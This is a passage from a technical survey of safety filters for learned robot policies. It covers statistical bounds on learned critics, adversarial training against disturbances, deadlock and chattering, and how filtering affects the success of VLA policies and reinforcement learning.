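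Raising confidence from 95 to 99.9 percent takes only 2.3 times as many clean runs, whereas lowering the bound on failure probability tenfold takes ten times as many. Lin and Bansal therefore set β, the allowed chance that the guarantee is wrong, to 10⁻¹⁶ and still get a failure bound of ε = 0.001 percent from 3,684,118 clean runs. An earlier version of the method accepted no failures, which limited the certified set to 56 percent of the state space. Tolerating some failures extended the set to 81 percent and lowered its guaranteed safe share only from 99.999 to 99.974 percent.

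The size of the certified set still depends on how good the learned values are. In another example, a rocket had to land without entering forbidden zones, and no threshold gave a set that was 99.99 percent safe. Lin and Bansal then retrained the network on the outcomes of simulated runs and penalised optimistic errors far more than pessimistic ones. The new network gave a certified set covering 19 percent of the state space.

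This many runs is realistic only in simulation, since 3,684,118 runs of ten seconds each would take one physical robot 426 days without a pause. The simulated systems also had no disturbances, and Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work.

### When a statistical bound stops applying

The bounds assume that later cases come from the same distribution as the test cases and that all cases are independent. Steps within an episode are not independent, so 200 episodes of 500 steps count as 200 cases, not 100,000.

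A bound on the failure rate can be invalid if the developer used the same test episodes to choose the threshold. Suppose a developer tries ten thresholds, each with a true failure rate of 13.9 percent, and tests each in 20 episodes. Each threshold has a 5 percent chance of having no failures in its test, so there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will have none. A developer who picks a threshold this way has to test it again on new episodes to get a valid bound.

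A bound per episode also allows many failures over a robot's working life. At a failure rate of 0.1 percent, the robot has a 63 percent chance of failing at least once in 1,000 episodes.

Replacing the nominal policy can invalidate the bound. If a cautious policy never approaches the boundary of the safe set, even a useless filter will pass 3,000 tests, because it never has to intervene. Those tests provide no evidence about how the filter will perform with a policy that does approach the boundary. A new opponent can have the same effect. Wu and colleagues point out that the states a robot visits depend on the opponent's strategy, so a policy that stays within a violation limit against its training opponents may exceed it against a new one.

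A new scene also changes the distribution. For example, Chen and colleagues' critics for a humanoid robot missed far more failures on the real robot than in simulation.

The filter's interventions change which states the robot visits, so a critic tested on recordings of the unfiltered policy is not tested on the states that the robot reaches after a correction. Lin and Bansal's bound avoids part of this problem because it does not involve the nominal policy. But it limits the unsafe share of the set S, and a filtered robot visits some parts of S more often than others. A nominal policy that steers towards unsafe states keeps the robot near the boundary, where a critic's errors tend to occur.

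Suppose 0.01 percent of the states in S are unsafe, and all of them lie in a thin boundary layer that makes up 1 percent of S. If the robot spends half its time in that layer, 0.5 percent of the states it visits are unsafe, 50 times the certified share. To get a bound for the filtered robot, the developer has to test the filter and policy together in the intended scene, and repeat the tests when any of the three changes.

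### Training against an adversary

To make a worst-case claim, the designer lists the conditions under which the robot must be safe, such as every push of up to 50 newtons, and promises safety under all of them, however often each occurs. Nguyen and colleagues compare this with lifts, which engineers certify for every load up to 300 kg rather than for 95 percent of such loads. They argue that worst-case safety is not necessarily too cautious, because the designer chooses the conditions.

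Random tests are a poor way to check such a promise. The more ways there are to disturb a robot, the less likely a random disturbance is to come close to the worst one. Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2022), in *ISAACS*, therefore train an adversary. The method uses three networks: a critic Q(x, u, d), a fallback policy that chooses the action u to raise the score, and an adversary that chooses the disturbance d to lower it. After each simulated step, the training target for the critic is

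(1 − γ) g(x′) + γ min{ g(x′), Q(x′, u′, d′) }

where x′ is the next state, and u′ and d′ are the choices of the two policies there. This is the discounted safety Bellman equation with an opponent. The adversary learns in more frequent updates than the fallback policy, so it can adapt to the current fallback. The algorithm also keeps the most successful earlier adversaries as opponents, which makes it harder for the fallback to specialise against a single one.

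The test system was a simulated car with five state variables on a straight road with obstacles. Five variables are few enough to compute an exact solution on a grid of 91 million points, about 39 per axis. Compared with that solution, the critic had a false-safe rate of 1.4 percent and a false-unsafe rate of 20.4 percent. The learned fallback policy failed in 10.4 percent of the states from which the exact policy could stay safe against the worst disturbance.

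Hsu and colleagues then compared several filters on 395 starting states while the exact worst-case adversary disturbed the car.

| Rule for accepting an action | Safety rate | Dynamics model at runtime |
|---|---|---|
| The critic's score is at least 0 | 94% | No |
| The critic's score is at least 0.05 | 100% | No |
| The fallback wins a simulated match against the learned adversary | 99% | Yes |
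| The fallback stays safe under all permitted disturbances | 100% | Yes |

The test began from states where the learned fallback could survive the worst disturbance, so it measures when the filters intervene rather than how good the fallback is. Two rules were perfect in this test, but only the one that considers all permitted disturbances has a proof. The threshold of 0.05 was tuned by hand, which is difficult to do before the robot is in use.

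To prove an action safe, the filter simulates one nominal action followed by the fallback policy and adds a simple controller that holds the car near the simulated path. At each future step, it computes a region that contains every position the disturbances could push the car to. If no region touches an obstacle, the filter accepts the action. With a horizon of H steps, this guarantees safety for at least H + 1 steps, or indefinitely if the path ends in a set known to be invariant under all permitted disturbances. The guarantee holds however poorly the networks are trained, because a poor fallback only makes the filter reject more actions.

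The guarantee comes from the dynamics model and the disturbance bound, and learning only makes the filter less restrictive. The theorem also requires a bound on the error of the linear equations the filter uses near the path. In the experiment, Hsu and colleagues allowed for this error by widening the disturbance bound by 5 percent, so the proof applies to the tested filter only if 5 percent is enough to cover the error.

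### Gameplay filters

Computing regions that account for all disturbances becomes too conservative for a robot with many joints. Nguyen and colleagues return to the simulated match and extend ISAACS training to four-legged robots with 36 state variables and 12 action dimensions. Their gameplay filter simulates the nominal action, followed by the learned fallback against the learned adversary, and accepts the action if the robot reaches a stable stance without falling. The filter is not model-free at runtime because it runs a physics simulator on the robot.

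The stable stance requirement matters because a filter that only checks for falls during the simulated period will accept an action even if the robot would fall one step after that period ends. In simulation, this weaker check led to more falls as the period got shorter. The gameplay filter remained 100 percent safe even with a ten-step period, but it intervened more often.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the filter, which had been trained for forces of up to 50 newtons, on a real Spirit S40 robot. They tugged the robot as it walked, and also had it walk over irregular terrain that was not part of the training. They caution that nobody can reproduce such tugs exactly, so the comparison is rough.

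| Filter on the S40 | Runs without a fall, tugging | Runs without a fall, irregular terrain | Average time to goal on irregular terrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 16 s |
| Learned critic | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 34 s |
| Gameplay | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 41 s |

The peak force in every failed run of the gameplay filter was at least 52.7 newtons, just over the design limit. The ten clean runs on irregular terrain are still compatible with a failure rate of 26 percent, by the formula for clean episodes. On a second robot, a Unitree Go2, the filter prevented falls in 8 of 10 runs and failed only under forces above 100 newtons. The manufacturer's walking controller prevented falls in 7 of 10, so the filter's advantage on that robot is small.

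The argument for the simulated match is that a strategy that beats the strongest opponent also beats every other. This argument fails if the learned adversary is not the strongest opponent. To test whether it was, Nguyen and colleagues trained a new adversary against each finished filter in simulation and played 1,000 games per pairing, always from the same starting states.

| Disturbance | Safety rate, gameplay filter | Safety rate, critic filter |
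|---|---|---|
| Random | 84% | 86% |
| Random, always at full strength | 89% | 86% |
| Adversary trained against the critic filter | 45% | 44% |
| Adversary trained against the gameplay filter | 3% | 10% |

Both filters would have seemed fairly safe if tested only with random disturbances. The gameplay filter failed in 97 percent of games against an adversary trained to defeat it. Some of these failures may have been unavoidable, because from many starting states the robot may be unable to withstand 50 newtons applied in the worst possible way. However, the fallback policy without a filter survived the same adversary in 17 percent of games, so some of the filter's failures were avoidable.

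A stress test gives only an upper limit on worst-case safety, because training may not find the strongest attack. The critic filter stayed safe in 44 percent of games when facing the adversary trained to defeat it, but in only 10 percent when facing a different adversary.

Nguyen and colleagues have no proof that their training converges, and they say that the filter should not be the only safeguard where a failure would be catastrophic. *MAGICS* (2024) proves that a related algorithm converges locally, meaning that training reaches a certain kind of equilibrium if it starts close enough to it. At that equilibrium, small changes to the adversary's network no longer make the adversary stronger, but a completely different attack still might. The theorem therefore gives no bound on the disturbances that a trained filter can withstand.

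### Errors and attacks in what the filter observes

The adversaries in ISAACS and the gameplay filter disturb the robot's motion but not its observations. Both methods assume an accurate estimate of the robot's state, so their results do not cover an attacker who manipulates the sensors.

If the braking robot's distance reading is 5 cm too high, a least-restrictive filter brakes 5 cm too late and the robot hits the wall at about 0.45 m/s. A designer who knows that no reading is off by more than 5 cm can prevent this by treating the wall as 5 cm closer. Nguyen and colleagues similarly suggest enlarging the failure set and the disturbance bound to handle moderate estimation errors. Broken sensors and hidden objects cause larger errors, which require a filter that accounts for what the robot does not know.

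A limit on how fast the network's score can change helps protect a filter that works from images, and the developer needs to know only the network, not the robot. If the score changes by at most L per unit of change in the image, an attack of size e can raise it by at most Le, and raising the threshold by Le cancels the effect. But even in a small colour image, changing each of the 49,152 numbers by 0.01 gives a total change of 0.01 × √49,152, or about 2.2. With L = 1 and scores between −1 and 1, raising the threshold by that much would make the filter reject every action.

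## Why filtering a trained policy can lower its success rate

A filter can keep a robot safe and still stop it from doing its job. To measure this cost, suppose a developer runs every episode twice from the same starting state, once without the filter and once with it. Some episodes fail without the filter but succeed with it, so the filter has rescued them. Others succeed without the filter but fail with it, so the filter has broken them. The rest end the same way in both runs, which gives

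change in success rate = share of episodes rescued − share of episodes broken

A filter can change the outcomes of many episodes while barely changing the success rate. If the rate rises from 35 to 40 percent, we can't tell from those two numbers alone whether the filter turned 5 percent of the episodes from failures into successes and caused no new failures, or turned 40 percent into successes and 35 percent into failures.

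The same filters can also rank differently on success, safety and safe-success rates. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two filters with the VLA policy π0.5 on SafeLIBERO, which Hu and colleagues created for AEGIS by adding obstacles to simulated tasks. The table covers one group of tasks, with a fixed obstacle in the robot's path and 200 episodes per row.

| Filter | Success rate | Safety rate | Safe-success rate |
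|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 35.5% | 29.0% |
| Locates the obstacle once, at the start | 55.0% | 64.0% | 36.5% |
| Attention-guided | 82.5% | 59.0% | 52.0% |

The filter that locates the obstacle once has the lowest success rate, the highest safety rate and the second-highest safe success rate. The success rate includes tasks that the robot completed by pushing the obstacle aside, so a filter that prevents such a success appears to do harm. The safety rate can also mislead, because a robot that never moved would score 100 percent. Safe success requires the robot to complete the task safely, but it does not show whether the other episodes ended in a collision or with the robot standing still.

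### How often unfiltered policies succeed unsafely

The more often a policy succeeds by unsafe means, the more successes a filter can turn into failures. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran 24 VLA policies without filters on simulated tasks from LIBERO and RoboCasa-365, a collection of kitchen tasks. They checked each episode against up to eight limits, including the kinds that Bolla used, such as a 200-newton ceiling on contact force. They dropped a limit when the task required breaking it, as when the robot must tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack.

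Fifteen of the 18 policies on LIBERO completed more than 90 percent of their tasks, yet they broke a limit in 18 to 28 percent of episodes. In the kitchen tasks, 38 to 56 percent of successes were unsafe, depending on the policy. The policy with the highest success rate on these tasks, 81.9 percent, ranked sixth of nine for safety.

Across 18,000 episodes, the policies broke a limit in 58 percent of their failures and 22 percent of their successes. Successes were much more common, so these percentages amount to about 1,700 unsafe failures and 3,300 unsafe successes. A filter that enforced every limit would therefore interfere with about twice as many successes as failures. Even if it turned all the unsafe failures into successes, about half of the unsafe successes would still have to be completed safely to keep the success rate from falling.

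Preventing violations cannot by itself rescue an episode that fails without one, so the share of failures a filter could rescue depends on the policy. In another benchmark, *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), violations occurred in 28.8 percent of failures by the VLA policy OpenVLA-OFT and in 54.4 percent of failures by ACT, a weaker policy.

Some tasks may be impossible to complete within the limits a filter enforces. When the robot had to move an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful run of every policy broke a limit. A filter that enforced the limits could succeed only by steering the robot through the task in a way that none of the policies had. Fan and colleagues note that the task or the limit may be at fault. The average safety rate in the kitchen depends heavily on the force limit. It rises from 49.1 to 76.8 percent with a limit of 500 newtons and falls to 26.3 percent with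 a limit of 100 newtons.

### An over-cautious safe set

A filter that underestimates what the robot can do slows it down. The braking robot can stop in time if its speed is at most √(2ad). If the filter assumes half the true deceleration, it permits only √(ad), about 71 percent of that speed. With a = 2 m/s² and the wall 0.25 m away, the limit drops from 1 to 0.71 m/s, and slowing to a stop at the wall takes 0.71 seconds instead of 0.5. The robot still arrives, but it may be too late if the episode has a time limit.

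The delay is worse for a filter that limits the approach speed to αd, such as the safe-velocity filter of Molnar and colleagues. Even at the highest permitted speed, the robot needs ln(100)/α seconds to go from 1 m away from an obstacle to 1 cm away, which is 2.3 seconds at α = 2 and 23 seconds at α = 0.2. A low α hardly affects a drone that flies past an obstacle, but when an arm has to pick up a cup right beside an obstacle, the slow approach can use up most of an episode.

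Extra clearance can also make a task impossible. A gripper 10 cm wide fits through a 14 cm gap with 2 cm to spare on each side. If the designer enlarges the obstacles by 3 cm to allow for camera errors, the filter no longer lets the gripper through, and every task that requires passing through the gap fails.

### Deadlock

A filter with an exact safe set can still trap the robot. For example, suppose a robot moves in a plane at exactly the commanded velocity, starting at (5, 0) with its goal at the origin. The nominal policy commands the velocity −x, where x is the robot's position, so the velocity points straight at the goal. A round obstacle of radius 1 has its centre at (3, 0). At the edge of the obstacle, at (4, 0), the nominal velocity is (−4, 0), which points directly into the obstacle. A CBF filter removes the part of the velocity that points into the obstacle, which leaves zero velocity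 here, so the robot stays at (4, 0).

Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, call such a point an undesired equilibrium and show how to find it. For this robot, the condition is

h(x) = 0 and u_nominal(x) = δ∇h(x) for some δ < 0

At these points, the robot is on the boundary of the safe set and the nominal policy pushes it straight against that boundary. The points are the same for every α and every valid h that describes the same safe set, so tuning α cannot remove them.

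Whether the robot gets stuck in practice depends on the shape of the obstacle. When the policy pushes the robot against the boundary, the robot slides in whichever direction brings it closer to the goal. On the round obstacle, (4, 0) is the boundary point farthest from the goal, so a robot that arrives slightly to one side slides around the obstacle and reaches the goal. If the obstacle is a box with a flat face towards the robot, the middle of that face is closer to the goal than the points beside it, so the robot slides to the middle and stays there. A dent in the obstacle has the same effect, as Mestres and colleagues show with a peanut-shaped obstacle.

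Enclosing the obstacle in an ellipse removes the corners, but the robot can still get stuck. An ellipse 30 cm wide and 4 cm thick is nearly flat in the middle of the broad side facing the robot, with a radius of curvature of about 112 cm. If the goal lies straight behind the ellipse and less than 112 cm from that point, a robot that always heads for the goal gets stuck there.

Mestres and colleagues study a single bounded obstacle in the plane and assume that each undesired equilibrium is either a trap, which attracts nearby paths, or a saddle point, which nearly all paths leave. They prove that there is one more saddle point than there are traps, so the number of undesired equilibria is odd. The round obstacle has one saddle point and no trap, while the box has a trap on its face and a saddle point at each of two corners. Changing the nominal controller does not always prevent trapping.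 Mestres and colleagues construct an obstacle that traps a simulated system under every linear controller that would reach the goal without the filter. In three dimensions, a filtered system can also circle on an obstacle's surface forever.

These theorems assume a known model, unbounded actions and a nominal controller that always heads for one point. A VLA policy selects its actions partly at random and responds to new images, so it may escape a deadlock. The theorems show where a filter can cause deadlock but not how often this would happen with a real policy.

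### Chattering between policy and filter

When the policy keeps driving the robot towards an unsafe state, a smooth filter tends to hold the robot still, while an abrupt one can make it shake. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026) describes a humanoid whose policy had to follow a reference motion that passed through an obstacle. The filter kept the hand outside the obstacle, so the hand fell behind the reference, and the policy reached forward again. The robot oscillated violently and displaced a ball. Its movements were also jerky in runs without a violation.

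The shaking can itself cause a failure, for instance by loosening a grasp or disturbing the robot's balance. A smoother filter reduces the shaking, but the robot still cannot follow a reference that runs through an obstacle, so either the reference or the policy has to change.

### When the target counts as an obstacle

A gripper has to touch the object it picks up, so a filter that treats every object as an obstacle makes grasping impossible. AEGIS avoids this by treating only one object as an obstacle. It selects and locates that object once, at the start, so the recorded position is out of date if the object moves. A filter that treats everything except the target as an obstacle has to update the target during the task, because a robot that puts a bowl on a plate must approach first the bowl and then the plate.

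Park and colleagues obtain the current target from the policy itself. π0.5 is a transformer, a network with many attention heads, each of which computes how strongly the robot's next actions draw on each patch of the camera image. The researchers recorded all the heads during four episodes and found a few that concentrate on the object the policy is moving towards. Their filter uses one of these heads for all tasks and needs no further training of π0.5. It works in four steps:

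1. A segmentation network outlines every movable object. At the start of the episode, the filter fits an ellipsoid to each object using depth images, and from then on it updates only the ellipsoid's position.
2. For each object, the filter adds up the attention on the patches that the object covers, over the last several steps. It divides the sum by the object's area in the image, so that large objects do not win merely because of their size.
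3. If the highest score exceeds the second highest by a set amount, the filter takes that object as the target and removes it from the list of obstacles. If not, every object remains an obstacle.
4. A CBF filter with one constraint per obstacle corrects the proposed gripper movement. If no movement satisfies all the constraints, the robot stops.

Extracting the attention takes 0.8 milliseconds. The whole filter takes 49 milliseconds, just under the 50 available at 20 steps per second, and image segmentation takes the largest share of that time.

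The main comparison was with a filter that locates the obstacle once at the start, as AEGIS does, but uses exact positions from the simulator. Park and colleagues also added scenes in which the obstacle moves for 1.5 seconds and then stops. The table averages their results over eight groups of tasks with fixed obstacles and four with moving ones.

| Filter | Fixed: success | Fixed: safety | Fixed: safe success | Moving: success | Moving: safety | Moving: safe success |
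|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.4% | 17.7% | 15.8% | 69.4% | 23.8% | 21.4% |
| Locates the obstacle once | 70.4% | 79.2% | 59.4% | 63.5% | 29.3% | 25.5% |
| Attention-guided | 69.3% | 72.6% | 56.8% | 69.1% | 73.1% | 55.8% |

With fixed obstacles, the attention-guided filter did almost as well as the one with exact positions. With moving obstacles, it safely completed more than twice as many tasks. The experiment does not show how much success the third step preserves, because no condition counted the target as an obstacle.

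The third step also makes the filter depend on the policy's attention. If no object clearly gets the most attention, the robot cannot touch anything, and if the wrong object does, the filter stops protecting it. In 80 episodes of long tasks under the other filter, Park and colleagues could distinguish successes from failures by the attention on the target early in the episode, with an AUROC of 0.89. The attention signal therefore tends to be weak in episodes that are already going badly, which may be one reason the attention-guided filter lowered the success rate in all three groups of long tasks. Like AEGIS, the filter protects only the gripper.

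### States the policy never saw in training

A policy that learns from demonstrations is reliable only in states similar to those in the demonstrations. A filter that pushes the gripper around an obstacle may move it into a state that no demonstration covers. The policy's next actions can then be wrong, even after the gripper has passed the obstacle.

In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested whether better demonstrations solve this problem. They trained two VLA policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, to put a sponge into a basket and to close a drawer with a Franka arm. An obstacle blocked the direct path in every test. Their filter works like AEGIS.

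For each task, every policy learned from 50 ordinary demonstrations and 150 more of one of three kinds:

- Ordinary demonstrations take the direct path, with obstacles present but not in the way.
- Varied demonstrations contain no obstacles, but the operator takes curved paths or paths shifted to the left or right.
- Avoidance demonstrations have an obstacle in the way, and the operator goes over it or around either side.

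Each success rate in the table comes from 20 episodes. Without the filter, the robot hit the obstacle in every episode, so the safe-success rate in the first column of results is zero. With the filter, it never hit the obstacle, so the safe-success rate in the other columns equals the success rate.

| Task and policy | Ordinary, no filter | Ordinary, filter | Varied, filter | Avoidance, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
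| Sponge, π0.5 | 30% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| Sponge, GR00T N1.5 | 35% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 45% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| Drawer, GR00T N1.5 | 70% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

In the first row, the filter raised the safety rate from 0 to 100 percent and cut the success rate from 30 to 5 percent, while safe success rose from 0 to 5 percent. The fall from six successes to one in 20 episodes could be due to chance. Over both tasks, however, π0.5 fell from 15 successes in 40 episodes to 2, a drop that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The rise from 35 to 40 percent for GR00T N1.5 is a difference of one episode, which is too small to show an effect.

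The gains from better demonstrations are much larger than the uncertainty. The three kinds of training set were the same size, so the gains do not come from more data. With 50 extra demonstrations instead of 150, π0.5 still completed the sponge task in 50 percent of episodes after varied demonstrations and in 60 percent after avoidance demonstrations. The benefit also carried over between tasks. When Huang and colleagues trained π0.5 on 100 avoidance demonstrations of the sponge task and 100 ordinary demonstrations of the drawer task, it closed the drawer in 65 percent of episodes, compared with 5 percent after ordinary demonstrations alone.

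π0.5 still needed the filter after training on the new demonstrations. Without it, the policy avoided the obstacle in 80 percent of sponge-task episodes after varied demonstrations and in 65 percent after avoidance demonstrations. With unfamiliar obstacles, those rates fell to 50 and 35 percent. With the filter, the robot had no collisions in these tests either.

Huang and colleagues attribute the results to coverage, meaning how well the training states match the states the robot visits under the filter. They give a short proof, using the triangle inequality, that if the new demonstrations are closer to those states than the ordinary ones are, adding them brings the whole training set closer. They do not prove that better coverage raises the success rate, and their proof assumes that the states visited under the filter are fixed, although those states change when the policy does.

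Deadlock could also explain part of the result. A policy trained only on the direct path keeps pushing toward the obstacle while the filter keeps blocking it, but a policy trained on several paths is more likely to go around. Success rates alone cannot distinguish the two explanations, but recordings of where the filtered robot failed could. If it usually stopped in front of the obstacle, deadlock was the main cause, whereas errors after it had passed the obstacle would point to unfamiliar states. Varied demonstrations should help in either case. Developers can also train the policy with the filter running, so that its training includes the filter's corrections.

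### Slowing down without leaving the path

A filter can avoid unfamiliar states by changing only the robot's speed. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer et al., 2025) describes such a filter for VLA policies and for diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually turning random noise into a movement. The filter converts each chunk of proposed actions into a smooth path. At every safety step, it checks whether the robot could move a little further and still brake to a stop on that path before anyone could reach the robot. If not, the robot follows the last braking plan that passed the check.

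The policy receives camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so its inputs when the robot has slowed down or stopped on its path are much like those in the demonstrations. The robot can therefore carry on when the person moves away. The safety proof assumes bounds on how fast people move, how large the measurement errors are and how closely the arm follows its path. In tasks that involve touching a person, the filter limits the robot's kinetic energy instead of forbidding contact. The limit is 0.001 joules for a robot that feeds someone with a fork.

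Römer and colleagues tested the filter on a real arm in three tasks near a person, one of them with two different policies. The average success rate was 79 percent without the filter and 80 percent with it. Every unfiltered episode violated a safety limit, so the rate of success without a violation rose from 0 to 80 percent. In one task, the robot sorted blocks while a person took others from the same table. It succeeded in 80 percent of 30 episodes with this filter and in 43 percent with a CBF filter, which often pushed the arm away from the demonstrated paths.

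The gap was even wider in simulation, where a ball moved across the table during three tasks. The two versions of the path-consistent filter averaged success rates of 69 and 72 percent, compared with 4 percent for the CBF filter. Without a filter, the policy succeeded 91 percent of the time under its usual controller but only 70 percent when the robot followed the smoothed joint paths that the path-consistent filter needs. Nearly all of that filter's loss therefore came from converting the policy's actions into these paths, and braking had almost no effect. The CBF filter failed every episode in two of the three tasks, so a better-tuned one might have narrowed the gap.

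Braking cannot help a robot finish its task when a stationary obstacle blocks its path. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, an obstacle blocked the direct path in every episode, so a robot that never left that path would have stopped and waited until time ran out, with a safety rate of 100 percent and a success rate of zero. Römer and colleagues designed their filter for moving obstacles and left replanning around stationary ones to future work. Waiting is a good response to a person reaching across the table, who will usually move away, but getting around a box requires another path and a policy that can follow it.

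### When filtering raises success

Filtering raises the success rate when it prevents a violation that would have ended the task and the robot can still finish after the correction. This explains TAIL-Safe's gains and some of AEGIS's.

Park and colleagues' results show how much this varies between tasks. Their success, collision and safe-success rates for the unfiltered policy can be used to calculate how often the robot succeeded in episodes with and without a collision. The last two columns give the overall success rate without a filter and with the attention-guided filter.

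| Tasks | Success in episodes with a collision | Success in episodes without one | Overall, no filter | Overall, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object suite, moving obstacle | 9% | 85% | 48.5% | 78.5% |
| Goal suite, obstacle near the target | 48% | 100% | 51.0% | 87.0% |
| Spatial suite, moving obstacle | 85% | 94% | 86.5% | 66.5% |
| Long suite, obstacle in the path | 39% | 88% | 47.0% | 35.0% |

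In the first two rows, the robot usually failed after a collision, and preventing collisions raised the success rate by 30 and 36 points. In the Spatial suite, the robot completed 85 percent of the episodes in which it hit something, so preventing collisions could save few episodes. Only 13.5 percent of episodes failed without the filter, and the filter caused failures in at least 20 percent that would otherwise have succeeded.

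The comparison does not prove that the collisions caused the failures, because an awkward starting position can cause both. The Long suite also does not fit the pattern, since the filter lowered the success rate there by 12 points even though collisions often accompanied failure. These tasks take more steps and involve more than one target, so the filter has more chances to block a necessary movement or push the robot into an unfamiliar state. Even with Bolla's lookahead filter, which uses an exact simulator, π0.5 lost some successes on long tasks.

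## Training a policy together with its filter

With reinforcement learning, a developer can run the filter during training, so that the policy learns what it can achieve under the filter's corrections. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) showed in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* that if the learning algorithm doesn't account for the filter, the safe action closest to the proposed one can be far from the best safe choice.

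For example, suppose a robot drives on two wheels with speeds u₁ and u₂, and its cost is (u₁ − 2)² + 10(u₁ − u₂)². The best action is (2, 2), which drives it straight at 2 m/s. If the filter limits the first wheel to 1 m/s, the nearest permitted action is (1, 2), which makes the robot swerve and has a cost of 11. The best permitted action is (1, 1), which has a cost of 1. Gros and colleagues propose searching the safe actions directly for the one with the lowest learned cost. For policies that learn by following a gradient, they derive corrections that account for the filter. They did not investigate how much performance the policies lose without these measures.

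### The filter as part of the environment

Oh and colleagues treat the filter as part of the environment. If the policy proposes action u in state x, the robot executes φ(x, u), where φ is the filter. The learner receives the reward r(x, φ(x, u)) and the resulting next state. It can treat both as effects of u, and does not need information about whether the filter changed the action.

Their theorem requires a perfect filter, meaning a least-restrictive filter that makes no errors. An action counts as safe if every state it can lead to lies in the maximal safe set. In every state of that set, a perfect filter satisfies two conditions:

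- φ(x, u) is safe, whatever the policy proposes.
- φ(x, u) = u if the proposed action is already safe.

A perfect filter doesn't have to choose the closest safe action as the replacement, so a filter that brakes fully whenever it intervenes can be perfect. A CBF filter that slows the robot early is not perfect, even with an exact model, because it changes some safe actions. A Q-CBF is imperfect for the same reason.

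The theorem has three conclusions:

1. **Safe learning.** The robot never leaves the maximal safe set during training, whatever policies the algorithm tries.
2. **Convergence.** An algorithm that converges on ordinary decision processes with bounded, discounted rewards also converges on the filtered one.
3. **Optimality.** Suppose a policy's return, its expected discounted sum of rewards, is within ε of the best possible in the filtered process. Run with the same filter, the policy is also within ε of the best return that any policy can earn without ever risking failure.

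The first conclusion follows step by step from the first condition on the filter. The second holds because the filtered process is itself an ordinary decision process. The third rests on this equality, which holds for any value function V:

max over all u of { r(x, φ(x, u)) + γ E[V(x′)] } = max over safe u of { r(x, u) + γ E[V(x′)] }

On the left, x′ is the state that follows the filtered action. The filter never returns an unsafe action and passes every safe one, so the actions that can be executed are exactly the safe ones, whatever the policy proposes. Both sides therefore define the same Bellman update. This update is a contraction, so it has only one solution, and the best return is the same in both problems.

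The proof assumes that every episode starts in the maximal safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that the rewards, the robot's behaviour and the filter do not change over time. The algorithm's own convergence conditions, such as enough exploration, must also hold with the filter running. "Safe" means a failure probability of exactly zero, so if random disturbances can be arbitrarily large, there may be no safe states.

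### Two routes to a goal

Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 when it reaches its goal and nothing before that, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step. A short route takes 20 steps, but the filter blocks it because the route passes through a place where the robot would fail on a later errand, after collecting its reward.

The reward does not count that failure, so an unfiltered robot does best on the short route and earns 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. A safe route takes 30 steps.

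| Policy | Return |
|---|---|
| Short route, no filter | 0.82 |
| Fixed on the short route, filter added later | 0 |
| Trained with the filter | 0.74 |

The second policy keeps attempting the short route and stalls at the filter. The third learns the safe route and earns 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74. Training with the filter therefore recovers the 0.74 that the fixed policy lost, but not the remaining 0.08, which is lost because of the safety requirement itself. The first and third policies have equal success rates because both reach the goal every time. If episodes ended after 25 steps, the safe route would never succeed, regardless of training.

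### The experiments in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the theorem on a simulated two-wheeled car in Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In one task, the car had to reach a goal without hitting four pillars or crossing a square wall. Policies for this task received 72 sensor values and trained for 100,000 steps. In the other task, the car had to drive fast around a circle inside the wall. Those policies received 40 sensor values and trained for 150,000 steps. Each method had five runs.

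The first of the two filters compared a learned critic's score with a threshold, which Oh and colleagues chose by trying several values. It allowed some violations, though fewer than either of the two unfiltered comparison methods. The second filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a learned fallback policy, and passed the action only if the car could come almost to a stop. It allowed no violations in any run, but it needs a simulator at runtime and rejects safe actions whenever the fallback policy is too poor to stop the car.

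The filtered policies matched or exceeded the returns of the comparison methods. On the circle task, the policy trained with the simulating filter performed best and learned fastest. A filter only restricts which actions a policy can take, so this advantage must come from easier learning rather than a better optimum. The unfiltered policies also trained in episodes that ended at the first violation, which discourages unsafe behaviour, so the comparison does not measure how much return is lost by enforcing safety.

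The count of zero violations covers only the training of the task policy. The critic and fallback had already trained for two million simulated steps, at least 13 times as many as the policy, and a critic needs failures to learn from. However, many task policies can use the same filter, so this training doesn't have to be repeated for each one.

### When different proposals have the same effect

The theorem applies when learning succeeds, but a filter can make learning harder. Suppose the filter caps the braking robot's acceleration at zero. Proposals of 0.5, 1 and 2 m/s² are then all reduced to zero and earn the same reward, so a learner that tries small changes to a proposal of 1 m/s² can't tell whether gentle braking would be better.

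Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. They compare two ways of training with a filter that executes the closest safe action. One treats the filter as part of the environment, as Oh and colleagues do, and the other treats it as the last layer of the policy and differentiates through it. The best possible return is the same for both, and for some algorithms that choose actions at random, so are the training updates.

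The two methods differ for policies that always choose the same action in a given state. Differentiating through the filter gives a slope of zero in the blocked direction. If the filter is treated as part of the environment, a perfect critic would also have zero slope in that direction, but a real critic's errors can leave a nonzero slope for training to follow. In simulations, differentiating through the filter did slightly better than treating it as part of the environment on a pendulum, but clearly worse on a quadrotor, a navigation task and a building's energy system.

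The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for corrections from the reward:

w‖u − φ(x, u)‖²

In principle, the penalty does not lower the best achievable return under a perfect filter, because the best policy can propose the safe actions itself and never incur the penalty. In practice, the weight w matters. The penalty greatly improved one algorithm on the pendulum and quadrotor but slightly reduced its return in the navigation task, where the shortest safe path runs close to obstacles. A policy that chooses actions partly at random will often incur the penalty on that path, which may lead it to take a longer one. With suitable penalties, differentiating through the filter matched or beat the other approach, but took 3 to 12 times as long to compute.

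### Filters that are too strict or too lax

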